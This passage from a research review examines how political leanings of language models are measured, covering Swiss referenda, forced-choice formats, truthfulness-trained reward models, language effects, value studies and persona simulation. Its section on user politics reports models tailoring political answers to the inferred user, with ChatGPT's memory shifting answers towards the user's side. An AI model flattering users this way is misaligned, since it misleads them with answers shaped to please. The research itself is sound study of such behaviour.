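Barmettler then ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), between a party's position and a model's agreement with it. ρ is −1 if agreement falls at every step to the right and +1 if it rises at every step. The average for the eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 in the referenda. ρ was higher in the referenda for all eight, and a shift in the same direction for every model would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

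The positive figure doesn't mean that the models lean right. A model that agrees most with the Centre party, followed by the Liberals, the Green Liberals, the Greens, the Social Democrats and finally the right-wing Swiss People's Party, has a ρ of only 0.09, even though it clearly sides with the centre. Five of the eight models did agree most with the Centre party in the referenda. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referenda.

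Barmettler's main explanation is that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but are less willing to support a specific bill that has drawbacks. However, the contrast between the two tests is less sharp than this implies, because Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a Swiss national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts did not. And the two tests cover different proposals, so the choice of topics could explain some of the shift. A cleaner test would present the same proposals in both forms.

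The models may also have memorized the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler replies that memorized results don't determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties are on the winning side more often than others, a model that reproduced the results would agree with them most. The models matched the majority about as often on votes held after their release, which is better evidence against memorization, although for two of them this comparison rests on just eight votes.

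Forcing a model to choose a candidate can greatly affect its answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test, first reported by TechCrunch, that covered nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Told to name one candidate without hedging, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent. But when real users asked ChatGPT for voting advice in the same elections, only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

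*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forced-choice formats. The model it examined gave balanced answers to all 84 of its open prompts. But other models lean left even when they don't have to pick an option. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play scenarios on topics such as forming a union at work, and seven leaned left. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, most of GPT-5.5's free-form answers showed at least a slight leftward preference. The format can therefore exaggerate or hide a leaning, but it is unlikely to explain all of the left lean.

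Separate scores for separate tasks would help more with this problem than extra political dimensions, which wouldn't solve it. Barmettler's analysis of Smartvote already had two dimensions, and a third would still describe answers to a questionnaire. A network built from questionnaire answers would have the same limitation, although one that included a model's reasons might show whether the model rejected a bill for its cost or its aim.

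### A habit of voting No

In the Swiss study, Grok 4.20 voted No on 94 per cent of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83 per cent. Barmettler classed 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative.

| Model | No to progressive proposals | No to conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 21 of 23 | 16 of 17 |
| Mistral Large | 18 of 23 | 15 of 17 |

If every conservative vote counts as +1 and every progressive vote as −1, Grok averages +0.10 on these 40 proposals and Mistral averages 0, so both look like centrists. A model that always voted No would score (23 − 17) / 40, or +0.15, because 23 of the proposals were progressive and 17 were conservative. If those numbers were reversed, it would score −0.15.

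Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change. This could also be called a political stance, since rejecting every reform favours whoever benefits from current law, but it has no fixed place on a left–right line. It is also uncertain whether the models have this aversion, because a real preference for existing law should not depend so much on the language of the question. Mistral voted Yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, but counting every refusal as No would still leave a Yes share of about 48 per cent.

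Grok was more consistent, voting Yes on 6 to 17 per cent of proposals in all four national languages. But in the Swedish study of writing assistance, the related Grok 4.3 usually supported nearly half of the proposals and usually opposed none. Grok's low rate of Yes votes may therefore come from the voting format rather than its politics.

Models can also have the opposite habit, a tendency to agree. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) classifies 36 of the 62 Political Compass statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. On the paper's scale from −2 to +2, a model that chose "agree" every time would score (36 − 20) / 62, or +0.26, which is slightly right of centre. Most models score on the left, so a habit of agreeing can't explain their leaning and may hide part of it.

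Researchers could fix this error by adding a dimension designed for it. They could ask about a policy once as a proposed change and once as an existing law that someone wants to repeal. A model that favours the policy would answer Yes and then No, while one that rejects any change would answer No both times. A dimension estimated from voters' answers probably wouldn't detect this habit, because few people reject every change.

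A network without this kind of control might do even worse than a single score. A model that rejected every proposal would oppose both a higher minimum wage and a cap on immigration, and the network would link the two positions, making a habit of saying no look like a closely connected set of ideas.

### Accurate answers that look partisan

A chatbot can also score as left-leaning because it gets the facts right. Suppose a test has eight questions about policy and two about climate science: whether the planet is warming, and whether human activity is the main cause. A chatbot gives four liberal and four conservative answers on policy and gets both science questions right. American liberals accept these findings more often than conservatives do, so the test counts both correct answers as liberal. If liberal answers score −1 and conservative ones +1, the chatbot averages −0.2. To score zero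 without changing its policy answers, it would have to deny one of the findings.

A fact can also start to look partisan when a party changes its position. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* points out that before Donald Trump, most Republicans readily cited the evidence that tariffs do harm. A chatbot that kept citing it after the party's shift would have appeared to move left.

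Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness alone produces a leaning. They worked with reward models, which score texts so that post-training can encourage the answers with high scores. They trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

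- scientific facts
- facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- questions designed to draw false answers from language models
- obvious facts and falsehoods generated by GPT-4 and Gemini

The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German quiz for voters and also found that larger models were closer to left-wing parties.

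Fulay and colleagues checked two simple explanations for the leaning they measured. The training data might have contained political opinions, but they found political content in at most about 2 per cent of any dataset and removed it before training. The leaning might also have come from wording, for instance if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the leaning on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so wording may explain one result out of four.

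The leaning also varied by topic. In the table, negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. Each number is the sum of the overall effect and the topic's own effect. The "ordinary" reward models were trained on people's preferences between answers. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained on truthfulness |
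|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

In the models trained on truthfulness, the left leaning was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values and interests. Climate change added almost nothing to the overall leaning, and the addition was not statistically significant. If the models leaned left because the facts favour the left, the leaning should be strongest where the two sides disagree about facts, and climate change is the obvious example.

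*Communications of the ACM* describes two other possible explanations: that no dataset is completely objective, and that models already associate truth with certain political views, an association that training on facts brings out. The closest later experiment makes the second explanation more plausible. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it 0.17 to the left. Answers meant to be balanced also moved it to the right.

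So defensible training data can push a model in either direction. Fulay and colleagues provide good evidence that training on these datasets moved their models left, but only weak evidence that truth leans left. Training the same models to prefer the false statements would be a useful test, because the leaning should reverse if truth caused it.

A chatbot can be slanted without saying anything false, which is the best reply to the argument from accuracy. Asked about a carbon tax, it could mention only the damage from floods and heatwaves, or only the effect on poor households' fuel bills. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers restricted one fact-checking bot to left-wing websites and another to right-wing ones. The left bot labelled 88 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly and the right bot 80 to 91 per cent, depending on the study and whether the headlines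 were true. Both were mostly accurate, so it is hard to tell from accuracy alone which sources a chatbot relies on.

Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy and selection separately. *NewsBench* (2026) begins to do this by sorting prompts into types, such as factual, loaded and normative, and applying a different standard of neutrality to each. An accurate answer about what causes global warming would then not count as a leaning. For an open question about a carbon tax, a grader could check which true considerations the answer leaves out.

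Adding another political axis would only give the accurate answer a second partisan score. The multi-level network is somewhat better because it separates the belief that humans cause warming from attitudes to climate policy, but it doesn't record whether a belief is true. The codebook on race, for example, lists the link between redlining and today's racial wealth gap as an intersectional rationalization. A chatbot that mentioned this link in a history lesson could look intersectional even if it was only reporting historical research.

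### The language of the question

A model can also answer the same question differently in another language. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) put Political Compass statements to several models in 33 languages, using versions adapted for 50 countries. They used a classifier to rate how far each answer agreed with the statement, then multiplied the classifier's confidence by 10 for strong answers and 5 for moderate ones, with a minus sign for disagreement. A moderate "agree" classified with 80 per cent confidence would score +4.

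For a small DeepSeek model, the average was −2.2 in Persian, −1.1 in English, 0.0 in Spanish and +1.2 in Amharic. The margins of error for Persian and Amharic are far apart, but those for English and Spanish overlap. The paper describes these averages as measuring agreement with the statements. Some statements are left-wing and others right-wing, so the model may simply agree more readily in Amharic than in Persian. Nadeem and colleagues also report the economic and social axes separately. German answers leaned progressive on both, while English answers were slightly conservative, particularly on economics.

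The Swiss referenda avoid some translation problems, because the government publishes its own summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 per cent of the proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick on 58 per cent and Mistral Large on 50 per cent. Llama voted Yes on 54 per cent of the proposals in French and 94 per cent in Italian.

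Barmettler found no sign that the models' French and German answers differ because they reflect local opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but the gaps between their cantons didn't match the gaps between the models' answers in the two languages, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a weak relationship. For Llama and Mistral, uneven skill in different languages seems a more likely cause.

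Language can affect every dimension, so adding dimensions only produces more scores that depend on language. Researchers should report results for each language and check whether the results agree. Networks also depend on how well the extractor handles each language. If the extractor misses more concepts in Romansh than in German, the Romansh network will look sparser even when the chatbot expresses the same ideas.

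### The politics of the user

Chatbots also adapt their answers to what they can infer about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent.

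Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat the usual test prompt as coming from someone on the left. When they asked the models who was likely to be asking, 94 per cent of the replies described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. On this view, standard tests partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

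Tailoring answers to academics probably doesn't fully explain the left lean. If it were the main cause, describing the user as a retiree should have changed the answers noticeably, but prompts that described the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American barely changed them. The models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to write from that point of view.

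Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project studied a more natural situation. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which had used memory.

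Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.6. Only the extra 0.1 points would be an effect of memory. The actual effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side, or roughly 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. A few answers changed much more. Without memory, a Michigan Democrat whose main concern was democracy got an answer that the judges rated neutral. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated it −3. In general, the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. They describe the results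 as preliminary.

The average shift is tiny compared with the effect of stating one's politics in the prompt. But the two studies used different kinds of questions, and ChatGPT may have known little about many of its users' views. A small slant could still matter if millions of people receive it in every political conversation, but the audit didn't measure whether the slant changed anyone's opinion.

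A single score would not show this kind of slant. If answers moved 0.08 points to the left for Democrats and 0.08 points to the right for Republicans, the average over equal numbers of both would not change. Adding political dimensions would not help, because the shifts would average out on those too. Reporting scores separately for different kinds of users, along with how far the answers move between them, would reveal the slant.

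The problem is harder for a network, because a prompt can affect values, attitudes, beliefs and reasons at the same time. If a model takes the user for a progressive academic, it may express support for collective liberation, endorse housing reform and cite the redlining maps to suit that user. The network would show these ideas as closely linked, even though they might be connected only by the model's guess about who was asking.

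## Do an AI system's values, beliefs and reasons fit together?

If a chatbot's ideas were linked only by its guess about the user, a network of those ideas would not predict what it tells the next user. The network is useful only if both the ideas and the links between them recur when the prompt, the user and the task change. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether the ideas recur, but much less on whether the links do.

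### Values in ordinary conversations

The largest study of an AI system's values is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which began with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that guided Claude's side of each conversation, including unstated ones. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the list could include "personal agency".

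It found 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. Helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness each appeared in 14 to 23 per cent of conversations and together made up nearly a quarter of all mentions. Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of conversations.

The most common values also varied least from task to task. This is partly because a rare value, found in 0.04 per cent of the sample, appears in only about 120 conversations, too few to be spread evenly over hundreds of kinds of task. But one would also expect this pattern from a model trained to be a helpful assistant.

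These service values don't help to describe a chatbot's politics, since hardly anyone campaigns against clarity. The values in the multi-level network are ideals that divide people, such as individualism or collective liberation. Ideals like these would be among Claude's rarer values, many of which depend heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues measured this dependence with an adjusted residual,

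r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)).

O is how often a value appears in a task, and E is how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. The value's share of all mentions is p, and the task's share is q. Suppose that of 100,000 mentions, 1 per cent are of historical accuracy and 2 per cent come from conversations about controversial events. E is then 20. If the value appears 120 times in those conversations, r is about 22.7. The actual r for this pair was 24.55, far above the 4.33 the researchers required for statistical significance. Likewise, Claude tended to express "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics and "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice.

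The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When Claude supported the values a user had stated, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. Like guesses about a user's politics, this mirroring could create false links in a network.

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, although it is easier to accept a plausible label than to come up with it independently. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may tend to find helpfulness in its own answers. Their tests don't show which of Claude's values go together, because they compare its values only with tasks and with users' values.

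### Stated values and chosen actions

The link between a model's stated values and the actions it chooses is easier to test. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values from a standard psychological theory, such as equality, loyalty and social power. They asked about each value in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 topics, including politics, inequality and the environment. In a separate task, the models were given the same settings and chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

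Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between values and actions. Their main measure is the F1 score, which they calculated so that it focuses on the values a model rejected:

F1 = 2R / (2R + M).

F1 is calculated from R, the number of cases in which the model rejected a value and also chose the action against it, and M, the number of mismatches. It is 1 if there are no mismatches. GPT-4o mini had the highest average F1, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest, at 0.18. Yet GPT-4o mini's answers mismatched in only 15 per cent of cases (1,144 of 7,392), and GPT-3.5's in 19 per cent. The two measures differ so much because F1 leaves out the cases in which a model endorsed a value and acted on it.

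The published figures allow an estimate of GPT-4o mini's answer counts. With an F1 of 0.564 and 1,144 mismatches, R must be about 740. The counts are approximate because the F1 is an average over settings.

| | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the value | about 5,510 | 415 |
| Rejected the value | 729 | about 740 |

GPT-4o mini chose the matching action about 93 per cent of the time when it endorsed a value, but only about half the time when it rejected one. Its overall match was 85 per cent, but a model that endorses most values and usually picks the favourable action would match about 71 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5, so stated values predicted GPT-4o mini's choices moderately well and GPT-3.5's hardly at all.

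Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. In one example about work in India, the model rejected social power but chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would call that ordinary management. Human annotators from the relevant cultures judged 88 per cent of a sample of the actions to be correct, so unsuitable actions could explain much of a 15 per cent mismatch.

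Choosing between two actions also differs from holding an attitude or a belief. The test doesn't show whether a model that endorses equality would support affirmative action, which is the kind of link an ideology network records.

### Recurring reasons

Researchers have paid less attention to the reasons models give for their stances. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) had six open models respond to the 62 Political Compass statements. They combined 21 roles, such as a person on the far right or a person from Brazil, with 20 wordings of the instructions. This produced 156,240 responses, and they searched the roughly 70,000 free-text ones for recurring reasons, which they call tropes.

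For each statement, Wright and colleagues separated the responses that supported it from those that opposed it and split both sets into sentences. A program then grouped sentences with similar meanings by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. They dropped groups of fewer than ten sentences, used the most central sentence to represent each remaining group, and had a language model remove groups that didn't state a reason.

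They found 584 tropes, most of which came from at least two models. On questions about social values, 32 tropes appeared under left-wing, right-wing and mainstream roles alike, even though the roles moved some models a long way across the compass. One of these shared reasons was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits.

Models in different roles often gave the same reason when they took the same side. This is some evidence of a stable link between a stance and its reasons, though the reasons may simply be the most common ones in the models' training data. The researchers grouped supporting and opposing responses separately, so they couldn't have detected whether models used one reason to argue both for and against the same policy.

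The tropes cover only about 20,600 of 570,000 sentences, or 3.6 per cent, so most of what the models wrote didn't fit a recurring reason. Some tropes are also too broad to tell ideologies apart. The trope that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all includes sentences about giving everyone the same opportunities whatever their background, which a colour-blind conservative could accept. It also includes a call for a more equitable distribution of wealth, which many of those conservatives would reject. A network with this trope as a node would hide the disagreement about equality that it was meant to show.

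### Beliefs about the world

Lopez-Sola and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on beliefs in the functional sense, meaning whatever helps predict a model's behaviour. They gave eight models two questionnaires, each questionnaire ten times, without a system prompt. One, on what they call primal beliefs, asks whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other has 42 questions with 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, morality and authority.

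The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions. All of them described people as equal and interdependent, and described the social and political order as unjust. They disagreed about whether morality has a transcendent source and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

"About half" probably overstates the agreement, because a position also counts as shared when every model rejects it. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and four models choose the first while the other four choose the second. All eight reject the third answer, so one of the three positions counts as shared even though the models are evenly divided.

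The researchers then added a one-sentence identity to the prompt. Telling the models they were AI agents or philosophers changed few positions. Telling them they were tax accountants changed more, and telling them they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes changed the most. Both tax identities moved the models towards putting humans above the rest of nature, which could matter for climate policy, and the ordinary accountant identity also moved them towards hierarchical authority. The primal beliefs hardly changed under any of these identities, but they did change after two copies of a model talked to each other for 60 messages, so they are only relatively stable.

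If several of a model's beliefs change when it is given a role, such as accountant, those beliefs may be connected, or the model may have learned separately what accountants tend to think about each subject. To tell which, researchers would have to change one belief without mentioning a role and see whether the others changed too.

The study also offers some evidence that beliefs are linked to behaviour. The more a prompt moved a model towards the view that moral standards are relative, the more often the model responded safely to harmful requests (a correlation of 0.66). But this was the strongest of many correlations in an exploratory analysis, so chance has probably inflated it. The same change of belief correlated with refusing harmless requests (0.53), so a general tendency to refuse could explain part of both results.

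### Attitudes across issues

Attitudes provide the most direct test of whether one part of a model's politics predicts another. *IssueBench* found that models have clear default stances on most issues, but this doesn't show that the stances are linked. In Alali and colleagues' tests of nine models, some stances changed under different prompts while others stayed the same. Grok-3-mini changed its stances least and Mistral 7B most. No prompting technique changed any model's stance on the oppression of Palestinians. If a model's attitudes were tightly connected, it would be surprising for some to change so easily while others stayed fixed.

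*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. The researchers had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 answer the 62 Political Compass statements as characters whose descriptions centred on a theme, such as history, politics or business. The business characters leaned towards free markets. But each theme mainly changed answers on particular issues related to it, so a character who favours deregulation won't necessarily have different views on punishment or religion.

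The best evidence that an AI system's views do fit together is the experiment by Graham and colleagues, in which fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on economics also changed its answers on other issues. This resembles Converse's dynamic constraint, in which changing one opinion changes others. The results on both sides are compatible if changing a model's weights affects more of its answers than changing its prompt does.

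Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the strongest case against stable structure. They tested whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. They divided 65 countries among five models and had each model answer a survey as a person from each of its 13 countries. The answers gave each country a score on six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and long-term versus short-term thinking.

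A clustering program then sorted the countries into groups, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller set of them. If the dimensions were closely linked, a few would produce much the same groups as all six. The researchers used the adjusted Rand index to compare the groups, which is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for random ones. The index was near 0 with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more.

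The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about the full grouping from a few dimensions. The groups would become more alike as dimensions were added even if the dimensions were unrelated, because a set of five includes all but one of the six in the full set. The rise above 0.8 is therefore not evidence of structure.

The index was just as low for survey data from people in the same countries, so these cultural dimensions are only loosely related among humans too. Because a different model answered for each set of countries, some of the differences between countries may be differences between models. The experiment gives good reason not to judge a model's cultural outlook from a few questions, but it is weak evidence that a model's political attitudes are unconnected.

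Their results on stability are a bigger problem for a network, because a network drawn from one version of a test might not reappear in another. On a survey of global opinion, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the text often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of the six dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism.

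Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that language models develop value systems of their own. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and it seemed to value some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they offered no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

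The forced choices followed a pattern, so a defender of the original claim could be right that they reveal a real ranking and that the neutral answer is a trained habit. But people who ask a chatbot about the value of lives rarely forbid it to say that all lives count equally, so the ranking may predict little about what it tells them.

### Knowing a belief system and displaying one

A language model can predict how people's opinions go together without displaying a belief system in its own answers, just as a political scientist can know which opinions American conservatives tend to hold together without being a conservative.

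GPT-4o has learned a good deal about which human attitudes go together. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on many topics. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change, for example, also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict their answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and all five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts.

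They used GPT-4o's predictions to calculate a correlation for each pair of statements. These matched the human correlations well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets. The figure was still 0.72 for pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o was doing more than matching similar sentences.

GPT-4o's correlations were much more extreme than the human ones, with many close to −1 or 1. Ma and Powell conclude that the model overestimates how strongly attitudes are associated, but their method would produce extreme correlations even if the model estimated those associations correctly. Suppose GPT-4o predicts answers of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for people who gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the other statement. These cautious predictions never reach either end of the scale, but their correlation with the people's answers is 0.94. Real people who give the same answer to one statement give many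 different answers to another, which lowers the correlation, whereas GPT-4o gave a single best guess each time.

Smaller models have less knowledge, or use it less well. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine open models predict which side users of a debate website would take. With no information about the user, the average score was 50.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. It rose to 56.0 per cent when the models were given the user's demographics, 56.5 per cent with the user's earlier stances, and 57.8 per cent with both. On politics, adding earlier stances to demographics helped little.

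*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models predicted survey answers more accurately from a description of a person's values than from attributes such as age, gender and education. This suggests that models have learned something about how human values relate to attitudes, which are neighbouring levels in the multi-level network.

Playing a person draws on this knowledge, and here the exaggeration is better established. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, had 28 models answer 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, in the roles of people with particular demographic traits. They then compared the constraint in the simulated and human answers, using two measures. The first was the share of variation that the main axis of a principal component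 analysis explains. The second uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which summarises how far all the questions depend on each other. For two questions with a correlation of r, the determinant is

1 − r².

It is 1 when the answers are unrelated and 0 when one determines the other. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.91, and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.36.

The simulated people had substantially higher constraint than real ones. Their answers followed the main axis too closely and lacked some of the weaker patterns found in human answers. Controlling for demographic traits also reduced constraint much more for the simulated people than for real ones. So if a model plays an elderly rural Republican, it may use the description to derive the person's view on guns and, separately, their view on abortion, without connecting the two. The views would then go together because of the description,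 just as the readers in the earlier example agreed on several issues because of their newspapers, though none of them had connected those issues.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found the same kind of exaggeration when models simulated respondents to three surveys about misinformation. Among the 377 Americans in the climate survey, the correlation between believing false claims about climate change and being willing to share them was 0.42. People sometimes share things they doubt, for fun or to show which side they are on. The link between believing and sharing was too strong among simulated respondents with the same profiles. The models also gave too much weight to attitudes such as trust in science and very little to whom the person talked to.

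Simulated opinions can also change too easily. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel. The participants had then seen other people's ratings and could revise their own. In 11 of the 12 models, the models' revisions followed other people's ratings more closely than the participants' revisions had, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those 11.

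Given these findings, researchers who ask a chatbot to play many different people and draw a network from the answers would mostly see how the chatbot represents the links between people's opinions, with those links exaggerated. They would learn little about how the chatbot's stance on affirmative action relates to its stance on housing when it isn't playing a role.

Learning which opinions people tend to hold together could still lead a model to link those opinions in its own answers. Training it towards one opinion may then also move it towards the others, which would explain why training GPT-4.1 on answers about economics changed its answers on criminal justice. This is only a conjecture, because none of these studies measured both a model's knowledge of human belief systems and the links between its own answers.

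### Strength of the evidence at each level

The evidence that ideas recur is stronger than the evidence that they are linked at every level of the multi-level network.

| Level | Do the ideas recur? | Are they linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Good evidence for service values such as clarity, but many others depend on the task and the user | Moderate evidence that stated values predict chosen actions in better models, and no direct test of links to attitudes |
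| Attitudes | Good evidence for default stances on many issues, though wording and roles change some of them | Mixed evidence, since fine-tuning on one issue moves others but prompts often change only a few |
| Beliefs | Moderate evidence from questionnaires about the world, which say little about race, climate or gender | Weak evidence, from several beliefs changing together under a role and one exploratory correlation with behaviour |
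| Rationalizations | Moderate evidence, from six older models | Weak evidence that particular reasons accompany particular stances, and no test of links to beliefs |

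## Could the network model be fitted to an AI system's output?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted the multi-level network to an AI system's own output. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Joseph and colleagues listed detecting ideologies in language models as a direction for research. They argued that an AI system may express parts of several ideologies at once. If so, it would be better to estimate how far the system follows each ideology than to give it a single label.

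Fitting the model to the tweets took less than ten minutes on an ordinary laptop, and the code is public. The hard parts of applying it to an AI system's output are choosing what to compare and getting reliable labels.

The closest existing studies work with words instead of ideas. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared the word associations of people and three language models. People associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness mainly with Republicans, and trust and joy with Democrats. The models distinguished less between the parties, and all three associated more trust with Republicans. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) grouped words that tend to occur together in texts about COVID-19 treatments and interpreted the groups as ideological discourses. It then added some of the texts to models' prompts and analysed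 the replies. The discourses therefore came from the texts, not from what the models write by default.

### Placing a system on human networks

In the simpler of two possible designs, researchers would add an AI system as a new account to the model already fitted to human writers. They would keep the base rates, the links and each ideology's preferred concepts (η) fixed, and estimate only the system's memberships (θ) and how many concepts it expresses overall (μ). Chen and colleagues similarly placed AI models, along with a Dutch party that the experts had not rated, on their map of parliamentary votes.

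The actor in this design is one version of a model with fixed instructions, answering in one language without web search or memory of earlier conversations. Changing any of these conditions could change the model's stances, as arguments in the prompt did in Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, so the changed system would count as a new actor.

A text is one reply in a fresh conversation. Replies are usually much longer than tweets, and μ can correct for this only if the extra length raises the rate of every concept by the same factor. It probably raises the rate of rationalizations more than that of other concepts, because tweets have little room for them. Researchers could ask the system for tweet-length replies or, better, learn the human networks from essays.

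The time period is harder to choose. Joseph and colleagues count how often an account expresses two concepts in the same year, but an AI system could write all its replies in an afternoon. Suppose that 200 of its 1,000 replies express concept u and 150 express concept v. If all the replies belong to one period, the number of co-occurrences is 200 × 150, or 30,000. The number expected from the two concepts' rates alone is 0.2 × 0.15 × 1,000 × 1,000, which is also 30,000. The estimated link is therefore zero, even if every reply that expresses v also expresses u.

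Treating each reply as its own period solves this problem, and the model's equations allow it. If the two concepts were unrelated, about 30 of the 1,000 replies would express both (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15). If 90 do, that is three times as many, so the link's strength is ln 3, or about 1.1. Tweets express too few ideas for this to work well, but a chatbot's reply can express many. Researchers would have to recalculate the human links in the same way, since a link based on a year of tweets isn't comparable with one based on single replies.

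This design is currently possible only for race, because nobody has published a multi-level codebook and network for climate or gender. The race network is based on tweets from influential accounts, and those tweets end in 2022.

### Learning new networks from many systems

The alternative is to learn new networks from the output of AI systems, with many model versions as the actors, each given the same prompts. This could reveal combinations of ideas that no human group shares.

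| | Placement on human networks | New networks from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
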